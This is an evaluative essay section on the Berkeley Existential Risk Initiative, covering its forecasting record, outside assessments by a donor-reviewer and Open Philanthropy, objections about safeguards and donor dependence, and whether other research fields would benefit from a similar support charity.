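BERI ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about its activities the following year. In January 2024, it also published a list of goals to hold itself more accountable.

BERI can forecast badly and still have an excellent year, for example if it predicts that it will add five groups and adds 12. If its goal was 12 and it added five, it fell short, even if it had privately expected to. Publishing both the prediction and the goal lets readers see how ambitious the goal was.

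Setting goals for 2024 is useful only if BERI later reports how it did. BERI's transparency page links to annual reports for 2020 through 2023 but not for 2024, although BERI updated the donor list on that page in July 2025. Donors who want to know which of the 2024 goals BERI met therefore have to ask.

In late 2021, BERI estimated that it would spend $2.3 million that year and about $2 million in 2022. Its tax returns show $2.45 million for 2021, close to the estimate, but it spent $3.43 million in 2022, about 70 percent more than planned.

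That was hardly a failure, since BERI had about $2.4 million in cash and pledges when it made the plan and then took in $6.86 million in 2022, including money for particular projects. But the error shows that BERI cannot forecast its own size even a year ahead, because its size depends on what a few donors decide to fund. The number of groups it serves and the dollars it spends would also be poor goals, because BERI could meet either one through a donor's generosity or by accepting weaker applicants.

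BERI's 2026 home page says that it exists "so researchers can move faster, think deeper, and do more", and lists its totals for groups, people and dollars beside this. These totals don't show whether researchers moved faster. BERI could measure that directly by recording when a researcher asks for a contractor and when the contractor starts work. A professor would learn more from a goal of starting nine out of ten contracts within a week than from the number of groups.

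### Outside assessments

Few people without a stake in BERI have publicly assessed it. Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* ends in April 2018 and records events without judging them. The most useful outside opinions come from a pseudonymous donor with a background in institutional investment, who compared AI safety charities on the EA Forum each December for several years.

BERI asked the reviewer to remove the section on it from the 2018 comparison after publication. The reviewer reluctantly agreed, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. The notice that replaced the section gave no reason for the request. BERI was mostly spending Tallinn's money at the time and may not have wanted small donors, but the public lost an outside assessment of its first two years.

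By December 2020 the reviewer had included BERI in the comparison again and found it promising enough to expect to donate. Academic research has prestige and connections to mainstream science, and the reviewer thought BERI could strengthen it while keeping the money focused on existential risk, which a direct grant to a university might not do. The reviewer's one worry was that BERI was close to a one-man operation. The reviewer knew Critch well but very little about Bernath.

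A year later, BERI would probably have been the reviewer's second choice, after the Long-Term Future Fund. The reviewer declared many conflicts of interest and asked readers not to treat this as a recommendation. In the 2021 review, the reviewer also described BERI as very unlikely to refuse a request unless it was illegal or close to it. By this account, BERI used its judgment when it chose groups and then mostly trusted them, so a donor who disliked the groups should give elsewhere. That weakens the reviewer's argument of the year before, because if BERI seldom refuses requests, the money it handles goes to work on existential risk only as long as the groups stay focused on it.

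The reviewer also doubted that small donors gained anything by restricting a gift to one group. If someone gives BERI $1,000 for CSER, BERI can shift $1,000 of its flexible money from CSER to another group.

These opinions are about BERI's strategy more than its results. The reviewer usually judged organizations by their papers, but BERI is a service organization and was relaxed about getting credit, so some of the papers it helped with do not mention it. In 2021 the reviewer also asked each organization they contacted which other organization it most wanted to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. The reviewer was in touch with FHI, CHAI and probably CSER that year, so BERI's main users do not seem to have favored it. This is weak evidence against BERI, because some organizations declined to answer and people can value a service without ranking it first.

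Grantmakers have looked at BERI more closely than any other outsiders, but they have published little of what they found. Open Philanthropy meant its $150,000 grant of January 2020 to help BERI establish new collaborations, and by that standard the grant did well: at the end of 2021 BERI had five main collaborations, two of which had started as trials, and ten more on trial. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $100,000 in general support. It also recommended more than $1.1 million for CHAI's computing cluster and described that grant as continuing BERI's work there. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the three grants explain what the money was for but don't assess what earlier grants had achieved.

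Repeat grants are still some evidence that the support worked. Open Philanthropy knew CHAI well, could have sent the money to Berkeley, and would have heard if BERI had botched the first contracts. But it already believed in CHAI and was deciding how to support it. Its grants show that BERI was a good way to deliver the support, but are much weaker evidence about whether the support reduced any risk. Open Philanthropy's dominance in the field also discourages criticism. The same reviewer noted that almost everyone qualified to evaluate its choices has taken its money or might want to.

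Of BERI's ten trial groups in 2021, six were at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Princeton, which are all on the list of universities that BERI's main program served in 2024. The other four were two groups at Cornell, one at Teesside and a student group at Yale, and none of those universities is on the list. This suggests that BERI dropped some trial groups, as it should if a trial is a real test, and that it tended to keep the groups closest to its existing network. The comparison is rough, because a university can stay on the list through a different group.

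### Objections and replies

Satisfaction is a weak measure of how well the support worked, because people tend to like a free service with friendly staff whether or not it is worth its cost. A researcher might rate BERI highly for buying a $2,000 computer and still prefer to have had the $2,000.

Satisfaction matters for a service meant to save people trouble. Researchers can always go back to the university, so they would probably stop asking BERI for help if it were slow or careless. BERI could learn more by asking users how much of their own grant they would give up to keep its help. It could also ask applicants it narrowly rejected in its open calls what became of their plans a year later, and compare their results with those of applicants it accepted. With a few dozen applicants the comparison would be imprecise, but it would not depend on guesses about what would have happened without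 BERI's help.

BERI lets universities avoid reform, because a university has less reason to fix its administrative processes when the people with the most money and the loudest complaints can go elsewhere. Berkeley might have listened to Russell, who is famous in his field. Now that CHAI can send its contracts to BERI, a historian who needs to hire an editor has lost a powerful ally in pushing the university to change.

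Berkeley probably would not have changed much for CHAI. The center is tiny compared with the university, and some of the rules that slow the center down come from state law. FHI pressed Oxford for change, with its largest donor speaking on its behalf, and this seems to have annoyed the university. The objection would be stronger if BERI served a large part of one campus. Even then, reform might produce something much like BERI. The State University of New York, for instance, relies on a separate nonprofit, the Research Foundation for SUNY, to employ people on research grants and buy what they need.

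One objection is that BERI bypasses useful safeguards. University rules give people without connections a chance at jobs, keep employees from steering money to relatives, and protect confidential data. The reviewer's impression that BERI hardly ever refuses a request makes this objection more serious, because refusing requests is how BERI would replace the university's checks.

Some of the most important safeguards, such as ethical review and agreements on patient records, apply no matter who pays. BERI also has a conflict-of-interest policy and audited accounts, and it advertises many of its longer jobs. The gap in safeguards is widest for short contracts and software, where a bad choice usually does little damage. BERI could answer much of the objection by publishing how many requests it refuses each year and why, without naming anyone.

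**BERI depends on a few donors and even fewer staff.** About 70 percent of the roughly $17 million it had received by July 2022 came from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and SFF, whose largest funder was Tallinn. BERI was meant to grant some of that money to others, but it might still have had to shrink if either Tallinn or Open Philanthropy had stopped giving.

BERI returned its FTX money without running short, and it has kept growing through two changes of director. At the end of 2024 it had enough unrestricted money to cover about two years of management costs. The groups it supports are less secure. If a donor stops paying for a laboratory's engineer, the engineer may lose the job even if BERI's reserves keep its own office open.

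The criticism that BERI depends on a few staff is harder to answer. A professor who uses BERI relies on one or two people who know the professor's contracts and habits, instead of a large, slow university office. If one of them falls ill or leaves, BERI may have no one to take over, whereas a university would have someone else to process the order, even if it took a month. This is a good reason for donors to pay for a deputy who can learn the work, even when BERI could get by without one.

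### Whether other fields need a BERI

If universities frustrate researchers in every field, it is odd that only existential risk researchers would have a charity like BERI. In 2022 Bernath asked on the EA Forum whether researchers on global poverty or animal welfare would benefit from the same service. He admitted that he knew much less about those fields. He suggested that less of their most valuable work might happen at universities, or that they might already have a similar organization. He doubted that they faced fewer bureaucratic hurdles.

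One reader thought the difference was where people worked. The reader's impression was that effective altruist work on the long-run future often happened at universities, while the movement's other work mostly did not. In those other fields, the reader said, university programs were typically one or two professors in a department, or large groups with only loose ties to the movement. The reader could not think of one that, like FHI, had enough organization and authority inside its university to take on big contracts. Bernath replied that size was not essential, since BERI also helped individual professors and had done some good that way.

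Individual professors are worth helping once a few large groups, or a generous donor, have paid for a charity's core operations, but starting with professors alone would be expensive. BERI's 2017 budget put its core operations at about $108,000 a year. Suppose a new charity for another field has the same core costs and serves 20 professors who each spend $10,000 a year through it, as the MIT group could with its grant from Open Philanthropy. The charity would spend 54 cents on its core for every dollar of help it delivered. With five centers that each spend $200,000 a year, it would spend about 11 cents.

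BERI's model also depended on private donors, who could choose whether to pay a university or a charity. A government agency normally awards a research grant to the university itself, with rules about how to spend it, and the professor cannot simply redirect the money. A field funded mostly by government grants would therefore have little money to send through an organization like BERI, however slow its universities were.

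Global poverty research has a partial counterpart to BERI in Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that employs field staff in many countries and runs trials with university economists. An American university would find it hard to hire 50 interviewers in rural Kenya for three months, and the interviewers don't need desks on campus, so the economists had a clear reason to want an outside employer.

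A charity like BERI could help with some animal welfare research. It could easily pay for a survey of shoppers or hire a programmer to analyze recordings of hens. It could do less for an experiment on the hens themselves, which would usually take place in the university's barns, under the care of its staff and with the approval of its animal ethics committee. Before anyone founds a new charity for such a field, a donor could pay an existing fiscal sponsor to handle contracts for three or four professors for a year. If the professors asked it to handle only a few software subscriptions, the donor would have learned at little expense that the field did not need its own BERI.
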